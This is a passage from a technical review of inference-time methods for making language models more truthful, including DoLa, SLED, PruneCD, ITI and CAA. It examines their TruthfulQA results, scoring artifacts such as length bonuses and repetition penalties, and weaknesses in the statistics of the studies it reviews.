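Only LLaMA-7B and Pythia-6.9B improved clearly. Four models barely changed, and the two Qwen models got worse. Without the softmax, the seven smaller models all scored between 59.7 and 64.7 on MC2, although their ordinary scores ranged from 37 to 58. Because such different models scored almost the same, the scores without the softmax probably reflect the benchmark's answer lengths more than the models' knowledge.

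Some of the baselines are uncertain because the main text and the appendix report different values. For the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, they differ by about two points. For Qwen 2 7B, the appendix gives a baseline MC1 of 35.5, which would turn DoLa's loss into a gain. However, the appendix's three baseline scores for that model are identical to DoLa's scores with the lower half of the layers. That looks like a copying error, so the table uses the main text's figures for this model.

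LLaMA-7B's gain also depended on removing the plausibility cut-off. With the usual cut-off of a tenth, its MC1 was 25.5, no better than with ordinary decoding, and its MC2 was 44.1. This is probably because a reference answer has many tokens, and a single one below the cut-off gives the whole answer an extremely low score. Chuang and colleagues' results with the softmax, an MC1 of 31.9 and an MC2 of 52.2, closely match the retest without a cut-off, so they probably scored these questions without one too, although their general setting was a tenth.

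### An earlier prediction with almost no content

The lack of change in models such as Mistral-7B has a simple possible explanation, which comes from Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 trivia prompts and measured the entropy of each prediction, which is low when a few tokens hold most of the probability and highest when every token is equally likely:

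H(p) = −Σ p(w) · log p(w), summed over all tokens *w*

The full model's predictions had an average entropy of 1.37. The predictions that DoLa subtracted averaged 11.75, close to the 11.76 of a uniform prediction over the vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. On average, the final and earlier predictions had fewer than one of their top 25 tokens in common.

Subtracting a nearly uniform prediction changes the output very little. When a distribution is this close to uniform, the 0.012 gap between its entropy and the maximum is about half the variance of its logits, so their standard deviation is about 0.15. The subtraction would typically change the difference between two tokens' logits by only about 0.2, so a false answer that leads by 1.0 at the output would nearly always stay ahead.

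This fits the retest's results for Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo 7B. Their best settings had no plausibility cut-off, and all three models' MC2 scores were within 0.1 points of their baselines. Without a cut-off, DoLa with the softmax gives exactly the same probabilities as the ordinary model if the earlier prediction is uniform.

However, a layer with a flat reading may still have a candidate. The reading may be flat because step 2 omits normalisation. If the state at layer 16 is a short vector, all its dot products with the unembedding are small, and the softmax turns them into nearly equal probabilities. Seattle could still rank first, but with a lead too small for the subtraction to change the answer. Suppose the short vector shrank Seattle's early lead in the first route above from 3.0 to 0.15. DoLa would reduce the final lead from 0.3 to 0.15, and Seattle would still win.

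Normalising the state first would restore much of the scale and would be easy to test. It might not make the reading useful, because the top 25 tokens overlap little, and scaling all the logits equally doesn't change which tokens rank highest. But as DoLa stands, its failure on a model is weak evidence against early candidates, because the method may hardly be subtracting them.

Yu and colleagues also found that in this model DoLa always selected the lowest layer of the block, which was layer 16 for the upper half and layer 0 for the lower half. This would be expected if the rule tends to select the layer with the flattest prediction.

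### Open-ended answers and the repetition penalty

DoLa clearly changes open-ended answers to TruthfulQA, which is surprising if it barely changes the order of the tokens. The first four rows below come from Chuang and colleagues and the rest from Yu and colleagues. The two groups used different automatic judges. Because a refusal counts as true, the last column gives the share of informative answers that were true. For the newer models, this share is an estimate that assumes every uninformative answer counted as true.

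| Model | True, ordinary → DoLa | Informative, ordinary → DoLa | True among informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.4% → 42.1% | 96.3% → 98.3% | 28% → 42% |
| LLaMA-13B | 38.8% → 48.8% | 93.6% → 94.9% | 35% → 47% |
| LLaMA-33B | 62.5% → 56.4% | 69.0% → 92.4% | 46% → 53% |
| LLaMA-65B | 50.2% → 54.3% | 84.5% → 94.7% | 41% → 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.9% → 79.1% | 42.0% → 66.5% | 74% → 69% |
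| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 84.8% → 72.0% | 44.7% → 74.2% | 66% → 62% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 73.4% → 57.3% | 51.3% → 89.2% | 48% → 52% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 78.2% → 78.1% | 76.5% → 91.1% | 72% → 76% |

DoLa mostly made the newer models answer more often. Their answers were correct slightly less often in two models and slightly more often in the other two. The repetition penalty alone could explain the rise in informative answers. It lowers the scores of words that have already appeared, and the prompt contains the instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, so the penalty makes that reply less likely.

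The repetition penalty divides a positive score by 1.2, so it lowers larger scores by more. Suppose the earlier prediction is uniform over 128,000 tokens, and the final prediction gives "I", the start of a refusal, a probability of 0.80. Its DoLa score is 11.5, which the penalty lowers to 9.6 because "I" has already appeared in the text. A token that has not yet appeared, with a final probability of only 0.15, scores 9.9 and is chosen instead. The model then answers the question rather than refusing, even though subtracting a uniform prediction does not itself change the ranking of the tokens.

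Fewer refusals are a weaker explanation for the LLaMA models' results. LLaMA-7B refused only 2.9% of the questions even with ordinary decoding, too few to account for its 12-point gain in truthfulness. The repetition penalty may still have contributed by discouraging the model from reusing the question's words. Asked how long to wait before filing a missing person report, LLaMA-33B answered with ordinary decoding, "You should wait 24 hours before filing a missing person report." With DoLa, it wrote that a person can be reported immediately, an answer that starts differently instead of repeating most of the question. But this is one example, and subtracting the earlier layer's prediction could have produced the same change.

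Chuang and colleagues varied the penalty for both DoLa and ordinary decoding on two reasoning benchmarks. The penalty improved DoLa's results and hurt ordinary decoding, so it alone doesn't explain DoLa's gains on those benchmarks. Neither they nor Yu and colleagues report such a comparison for TruthfulQA's open-ended questions.

The fairest control would be ordinary decoding with an equally strong repetition penalty. Using 1.2 for both methods doesn't achieve this, because dividing a raw logit of 24 by 1.2 lowers it by 4.0, while dividing a DoLa score of 11.5 by 1.2 lowers it by only 1.9. Until someone runs the matched control, the open-ended gains can't count as evidence that DoLa removes wrong early candidates.

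### Why two 2026 studies still found gains

Two studies from 2026 report that DoLa helps models that gained nothing in the retest. Mistral-7B appears in all of them, in one version or another:

| Study | Version and scoring | MC1, ordinary → DoLa | MC2, ordinary → DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Da Silva and colleagues | Base, with softmax | 31.6 → 31.6 | 48.1 → 48.2 |
| Da Silva and colleagues | Base, without softmax | 31.6 → 33.5 | 48.1 → 62.8 |
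| Sakai and colleagues | Base, 2023 protocol | 30.8 → 35.1 | 48.0 → 56.3 |
| Gao | Base, scoring details not given | 20.4 → 22.8 | not given |
| Yu and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | 47.1 → 44.3 | 65.1 → 63.6 |

Sakai and colleagues followed Chuang and colleagues' evaluation protocol, so their scores may include the same length bonus. Their statistics for LLaMA-33B are some evidence that they do. With DoLa, the best true option outscored the best false one by 14.8 on average. If the scores were log-probabilities, that gap would make the true option more than two million times as likely as the false one, which is hard to believe of a model that gets only 32% on MC1.

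Their results for Mistral-7B also suggest that the choice of layer to subtract hardly matters. They compared DoLa's usual selection rule with three new ones based on attention patterns. The usual rule chose from the lower half of the network and one of the new rules from the upper half, but all four gave an MC1 of 35.0 or 35.1 and an MC2 of 56.3 or 56.4. If the gain came from removing a particular wrong candidate, it should depend on whether the selected layer's prediction includes that candidate. A length bonus would be about the same for any layer with a nearly flat prediction.

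The results conflict less on FACTOR, a benchmark in which a model must pick the correct continuation of a passage from four options. On its news passages, Mistral-7B gained nothing from DoLa in Sakai and colleagues' study and only 0.4 points in the retest. Sakai and colleagues found a four-point gain on the Wikipedia passages, but the retest left those out.

Gao's best result is harder to dismiss. In *MechLens*, DoLa raised Qwen2.5-7B from 22.2 to 27.8 on MC1, a statistically significant gain of 46 questions, and from 39.2 to 48.2 on MC2. Mistral-7B gained only 19 questions and Llama-3.1-8B only 3. Gao suggests that DoLa works best in models where true answers emerge late. But by Gao's measure, far more true answers emerge late in Llama-3.1-8B than in Mistral-7B, yet Llama gained less.

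The length bonus is a less likely explanation for the Qwen result, because an MC2 of 48.2 is far below the 60 to 65 that the smaller models reached without the softmax. A better clue is that Gao's three base models scored only 19 to 22% on MC1 before DoLa, when guessing would score about 22%. Mistral-7B scored more than ten points higher in the two studies that used solved examples. Gao doesn't report the prompt, but a prompt without examples would explain the difference.

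Without examples to follow, a model may score the options largely by which words usually come next. Subtracting the prediction made at layer 0 or 1, which depends mostly on the current word, could reduce that tendency without removing any belief about the question. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B had a higher baseline, and DoLa lowered its MC1. Rerunning the base model with six solved examples would show whether the gain remains with a better prompt.

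LLaMA-7B and Pythia-6.9B are the best models to search for real early candidates, because their scores improved even with the softmax. A researcher could take the questions that DoLa corrects in these models and read the selected layer's predictions with the normalisation restored. The first route would plausibly explain those errors if the false answer scored clearly higher than the true one on most of these questions, and if its lead was much smaller when the same two answers followed unrelated questions.

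## Other ways of changing the answer during inference

DoLa performed weakly in retests, but comparing layers might still make a model more truthful, because the early-layer prediction that DoLa subtracts may contain almost no information. Several later methods keep the comparison but replace the single early layer with something more informative. Others change the model's internal states or final scores without such a comparison, and don't assume that a wrong answer formed early.

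### SLED compares every layer with the last

Self Logits Evolution Decoding, or SLED, comes from Zhang, Juan and colleagues (2024), in *SLED*. For each token, it works in four steps:

1. Read the logits at every earlier layer and work out how each layer's logits differ from the final ones.
2. For each layer, give every candidate token a weight. The weight is high if the change in logits points the way a training step would point if it were making that token more likely.
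3. Average these estimates over the layers, counting a layer for more when its change points clearly toward some token.
4. Move the final logits one step toward the average.

With p(w) as the model's final probability for token *w*, r(w) as the averaged estimate and α as the step size, the last step is

new logit(w) = logit(w) + α · (r(w) − p(w))

In an invented example, a model is asked for the capital of British Columbia and gives Vancouver a probability of 0.45 and Victoria, the right answer, 0.40. If the averaged estimate is 0.10 for Vancouver and 0.80 for Victoria, and α is 1, Vancouver's logit falls by 0.35 and Victoria's rises by 0.40. Victoria's logit was 0.12 below Vancouver's and is now 0.63 above it.

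Two of SLED's creators describe it differently. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*, write that SLED takes a weighted average of the predictions from all the layers. This is a simplification, since SLED averages estimates based on how each layer differs from the last one, not the layers' own predictions. The two kinds of average can favour opposite answers, as these invented cases show:

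| Case | Earlier layer | Final layer | Average of the two predictions | Favoured by the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer leads early | Vancouver 0.60, Victoria 0.10 | Vancouver 0.45, Victoria 0.40 | Vancouver 0.53, Victoria 0.25 | Victoria |
| Right answer leads, then loses | "×" 0.60, "=" 0.20 | "×" 0.40, "=" 0.50 | "×" 0.50, "=" 0.35 | "=" |

Rashtchian and Juan illustrate SLED with both kinds of error, using the British Columbia question and an arithmetic problem. In the arithmetic problem, a customer buys six toys at 10 tokens each with a 10% discount, and the model writes "6 × 10 = 60". After "6 × 10", many intermediate layers predict another "×", which would lead to the correct "6 × 10 × 0.9", but the final layer gives "=" a higher probability. Averaging the layers' predictions would help restore "×", but comparing the final layer with those intermediate layers would strengthen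 "=". If SLED corrects this error, it must therefore do so through other layers in which "×" was weaker. A method that corrects both kinds of error can't be used to show which kind is common.

SLED's reported results are good. The first version of the SLED paper tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, and an August 2025 revision covers Gemma, Qwen, Mixtral and gpt-oss models with 1 to 45 billion. Rashtchian and Juan report that SLED improves accuracy by up to 16% over both ordinary decoding and DoLa on two difficult datasets, and that decoding takes about 4% longer than with DoLa. But these are the developers' own results, and 16% is the best case. SLED's multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA also need to be checked with the added-constant control that Da Silva and colleagues used to expose DoLa's length bonus.

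Outside researchers have reproduced part of this work. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) reports results for LLaMA-2 consistent with the published ones, which the researchers obtained after updating SLED's code for newer models with advice from its original developers. The paper also describes a case in which both ordinary decoding and SLED correctly stated that the Paralympics are for athletes with disabilities, then wrongly concluded that the comedian Josh Blue, who has cerebral palsy, could not take part. If the model never retrieves the fact that Blue has cerebral palsy, SLED has no growing support for the right answer to amplify.

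### Following a trend, or following attention

*DeLTa* (2025) treats each token's logits as a series of measurements, one per layer, and fits a straight line to predict the logits of the higher layers. This is still a layer contrast. With three layers, the line's value at the third is

−1/6 × (first logit) + 1/3 × (second logit) + 5/6 × (third logit)

DeLTa counts the first layer's logit against a token, so it favors tokens whose scores rise with depth. It relies on DoLa's observation that higher layers generally give the correct token more probability. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a survey of 116 works completed in November, points out that scores can equally rise across the layers because the model is becoming more confident in a mistake. This is a practical problem, because the curves Da Silva and colleagues plotted for TruthfulQA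 rose together for true and false answers.

Sakai and colleagues kept DoLa's subtraction and changed only how it selects the earlier layer. They averaged the attention weights over all the heads in each layer, then tried three rules: pick the layer whose attention differs most from the final layer's, is most spread out, or is most concentrated. One of these rules had the best MC2 score in each of the six main models, sometimes by only 0.1 points. DoLa's original rule still had the best MC1 score in four of the six.

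The largest gain was in LLaMA-7B, where selecting the most concentrated attention raised MC2 from DoLa's 56.5 to 62.8 but lowered MC1 from 34.6 to 33.4. This looks more like a scoring effect than a correction of misconceptions. The same model scored nearly as high on MC2 with Da Silva and colleagues' control, which uses no earlier layer. A rule that found the layer where a false answer was strongest should also raise MC1, which measures whether the best true option scores above the false ones.

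### A weakened copy of the model

PruneCD, by Yu and colleagues, avoids reading an early layer. It runs a second copy of the model that skips a few selected layers but still runs all the others, including those near the output, and subtracts the copy's log-probabilities from the full model's:

score(w) = log p_full(w) − λ · log p_pruned(w)

The pruned copy's predictions are informative. On the same trivia prompts where DoLa's earlier layer gave nearly uniform predictions, the copy's average entropy was 2.27, compared with 1.37 for the full model. On average, 15.5 of the copy's top 25 tokens were also in the full model's top 25, compared with 0.43 for DoLa's earlier layer.

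To choose which layers to skip, the researchers removed one layer at a time and measured how far MC1 fell on TruthfulQA validation questions. They then skipped the layers whose removal lowered MC1 the most. For a model with 32 layers, testing each layer separately takes 32 runs, whereas testing every set of four would take 35,960.

They compared PruneCD with END, a method that tracks how each candidate token's probability changes across layers, summarises the changes as an entropy, and uses it to adjust the final prediction. The last column is the same kind of estimate as in the DoLa comparison:

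| Model and decoding | MC1 | MC2 | True | Informative | True among informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary | 38.6 | 58.6 | 88.9% | 42.0% | 74% |
| with END | 40.0 | 60.3 | 86.7% | 47.7% | 72% |
| with PruneCD | 42.8 | 61.7 | 92.8% | 85.2% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ordinary | 31.0 | 52.1 | 84.8% | 44.7% | 66% |
| with END | 32.2 | 52.4 | 87.3% | 40.1% | 68% |
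| with PruneCD | 36.1 | 56.4 | 91.4% | 65.7% | 87% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, ordinary | 26.8 | 45.9 | 73.4% | 51.3% | 48% |
| with END | 26.8 | 47.0 | 69.0% | 63.9% | 51% |
| with PruneCD | 27.6 | 46.8 | 66.5% | 87.5% | 62% |

With PruneCD, the models gave many more informative answers to open-ended questions, so caution can't explain the results. Both PruneCD and DoLa used a repetition penalty, which may have discouraged refusals. But the share of informative answers that were true hardly improved with DoLa, so PruneCD's subtraction probably did make the answers more accurate. In the 1B model, the overall truth score fell even though the answers it did give were more often right, so the two measures need separate columns.

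The selection of layers makes the TruthfulQA scores less convincing. Even if the validation and test questions were different, they share a style in which the true answer is often a denial. Removing a certain layer might lower MC1 because that layer helps the model write "no" or "not". Subtracting the copy without that layer would then make denials more likely, which would raise scores on this benchmark even if the model knew no more about the topics.

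The gains on other benchmarks are a fairer test, although the researchers also tuned the settings for each of those. In the 8B model, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points on TriviaQA, 0.6 on Natural Questions and 1.1 on StrategyQA. It rose by 4.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 77.2 to 81.4%. Those problems don't involve popular myths, so at least some of PruneCD's benefit must come from something more general than removing misconceptions.

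PruneCD can also correct an error that has no early candidate. In the first section's invented example, Seattle and Olympia both start at zero and rise late, to 4.5 and 4.2. Suppose the skipped layers had added 0.5 to Seattle and 2.0 to Olympia, and that the other layers contribute the same amounts without them. The pruned copy then gives Seattle 4.0 and Olympia 2.2. With λ at 1, the subtraction leaves 0.5 for Seattle and 2.0 for Olympia, so Olympia scores higher. The method requires a copy that is worse at this question than the full model, but the depth at which the false answer gained its support doesn't matter.

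Huang's survey describes other ways to build a weakened copy. One, called DeCoRe, masks the attention heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. The copy may lose ordinary language skill along with the unwanted bias, and comparing the original model with it then favors both.

### Adding a direction for truthfulness

Inference-time intervention, or ITI, changes the model's internal states as it writes. The researcher trains a simple classifier on each attention head's output to tell true answers from false ones, selects the heads where this works best, and pushes their outputs toward "true" at every new token. Contrastive activation addition, or CAA, does something similar to the residual stream. It averages the difference between the model's states for true and false answers, then adds a multiple of that average at the chosen layers. With N pairs of answers, the vector for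 layer *l* is

dₗ = (1/N) · Σ (hₗ(true answer) − hₗ(false answer))

Neither method looks for a wrong candidate. Both apply a general push, prepared in advance, to every question.

According to Huang, ITI raised the share of LLaMA-7B's TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative from 30.5% to 42.3%. More refusals can't explain that gain, since a refusal isn't informative. But the model also got worse at predicting ordinary web text, with its average loss rising from 2.16 to 2.41.

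Gao compared ITI, CAA and DoLa on all 817 TruthfulQA questions, using base models without post-training. The table gives the best MC1 score for each method:

| Model | Ordinary | ITI | CAA | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 27.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.4 | not tested | 27.1 | 22.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.0 | not tested | 25.3 | 19.3 |

CAA beat DoLa in Mistral and Llama but not in Qwen. Gao proposes that CAA works better in models where fewer than about 80% of true answers appear only at the end of the network, and DoLa works better in models above that threshold. Only Qwen is above it, and the difference between the two methods in Qwen wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.069). Gao also describes the relationship as consistent across the three models, but CAA's advantage was larger in Llama (6.0 points) than in Mistral (4.3), even though more true answers appear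 only at the end in Llama.

The significance tests are also uncertain. Gao reports p-values of 0.001 or less for CAA's advantage in Mistral and Llama. For the same scores, the two-proportion test that Gao used for DoLa's gain over ordinary decoding gives about 0.045 for Mistral, 0.004 for Llama and 0.31 for Qwen. Of these, only Llama's is below Gao's corrected threshold of 0.017. A test that pairs the answers to each question could give smaller values, but Gao doesn't describe one.

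The comparison between ITI and CAA has another problem. Gao tested both on Qwen with 3, 5 and 10 layers at strengths of 1, 2 and 3, and their MC1 and MC2 scores are the same to four decimal places at all nine settings. Two different interventions would hardly ever match so exactly, so the code may have run the same intervention under both names. CAA's higher best score comes from a strength of 5, which Gao didn't try for ITI.

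With 3 or 5 layers, neither method raised MC1 at any strength. Gao also tried 20 ways of scaling the outputs of various components up or down in four models. The best raised scores by 2 points, and the worst, which slightly weakened the late layers of Qwen2.5-7B, lowered scores by 28 points. In a separate search over 18 ITI settings in two small models, the largest gain was 2 points.

Using CAA to change 10 layers at strength 2 raised Qwen's MC2 by 1.7 points, while changing 5 layers at strength 5, a larger total, raised it by 0.1. The improvement with 10 layers therefore doesn't seem to come only from greater total strength. Gao applied the vectors where they were longest, and in a related measurement, right and wrong answers differed most in layers 23 to 27 of Qwen's 28. The 5-layer version therefore probably changed only the last few layers, and the useful additions were probably in lower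 layers. How much lower is unclear, so these results provide little evidence about the early layers.

CAA's gains may also depend on the benchmark. Gao built the vectors from 256 TruthfulQA pairs and then scored the models on the full set, so up to 31% of the test questions may also have been used to build the vectors. The average difference between true and false answers also includes any other differences between them, such as length, hedging and negation, so adding it could make the model favour careful wording. Gao does not report results for two useful controls, a random vector of equal length and a vector built from unrelated facts.

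### Suppressing surface patterns in the early layers

Gao's experiment with CrystalBoost comes closer to testing the hypothesis. During inference, CrystalBoost suppresses directions in the first half of the layers that Gao associates with surface patterns, and strengthens directions in roughly the last fifth that Gao associates with facts. If misconceptions usually depended on superficial early preferences, one might expect this to help a lot.

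The best of five settings raised MC1 from 21.8 to 22.3 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.0 to 20.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. These gains amount to about 4 more correct answers in Qwen and 13 in Llama, too few to rule out chance. Gao explains the Qwen result by noting that most true answers aren't readable before the final layer, so editing the internal states may have nothing clear to strengthen.

This is only mild evidence against an important role for early preferences, because a general "surface pattern" direction may miss the particular preference for Seattle over Olympia. The experiment also changed early and late layers together, so a benefit from changing one could have masked harm from changing the other.

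### Scaling the final normalisation

The least compute-intensive of Gao's methods multiplies the output of the final normalisation by a constant. A factor of 1.2 raised Qwen2.5-7B's MC1 from 21.8 to 24.4, which Gao reports as an 11.8% improvement with no extra computation. But this multiplies every logit by 1.2, which leaves the tokens in the same order, so a model that always picks the top token writes the same text as before.

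MC1 can still change, because it multiplies the probabilities of several tokens. In this invented example, each position has only two possible tokens:

| Option | First token | Second token | Whole answer | Whole answer after scaling by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.360 | 0.384 |
| False | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.364 | 0.358 |

The false option scores slightly higher than the true one before scaling, but the true option scores higher afterwards. This change is not a correction, because the model already gave a higher probability to the true option's first token before scaling.

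Scaling in the other direction also helped slightly. Factors of 0.5 and 0.8 both gave an MC1 of 22.4, and removing the normalisation gave 22.5. Small gains from opposite changes suggest that much of the variation is noise around a low baseline. Scaling alone should not change the ranks, but with a factor of 1.5, the share of true answers that stayed outside the top ten until the end rose from 85.9% to 95.7%, so Gao's procedure may have changed something else too.

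The example is relevant to the other methods because subtraction can also sharpen a prediction. If the weakened copy ranks the options almost as the full model does but with less confidence, subtracting some of its log-probabilities widens the gaps between them. Multiple-choice scores could then rise without any change in what the model would write.

### Stronger models and reasoning models

Gains on weak models may not carry over to strong ones, because an intervention can break right answers as well as repair wrong ones. Huang recommends reporting the two separately:

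repair rate = wrong answers that become right / all answers that were wrong

harm rate = right answers that become wrong / all answers that were right

Suppose a method repairs 10% of wrong answers and damages 5% of right ones. A model that starts at 20% accuracy gains 8 points and loses 1, a net gain of 7. A model that starts at 90% gains 1 point and loses 4.5, a net loss of 3.5. Gao's base models started near 20%. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which started higher, CAA lowered MC1, as DoLa did. Better-adapted edits may avoid this drop. Gao cites SADI, which adjusts the edit to each input, as reaching 67% on MC1 with instruction-tuned models that started at about 40 to 50%.

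Published tests of these methods mostly use open-weight models, because outsiders can't read or change the layers of a closed model. SLED has been tested on more of the recent open-weight models than the other methods. Rashtchian and Juan report that it improved accuracy in model families including GPT-OSS, whose models write out their reasoning before they answer. This is the closest these studies come to testing a layer contrast on a reasoning model, but we can't tell from an overall accuracy gain whether SLED removed an early misconception or prevented a slip later in the reasoning, like the one in the toy-shop example.

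Huang's survey proposes a more informative experiment. Researchers would find questions on which a middle layer departs from a reference chosen in advance, for example by favouring a false answer. They would separate the unedited runs that recover by the output from those that stay wrong, apply the same edit to both groups, and count how many wrong answers it corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. If early false candidates cause lasting errors, removing them should correct many of the runs that stayed wrong. If the edit makes recovered runs wrong, that would mean later layers had been using the same early state to reach the right answer.
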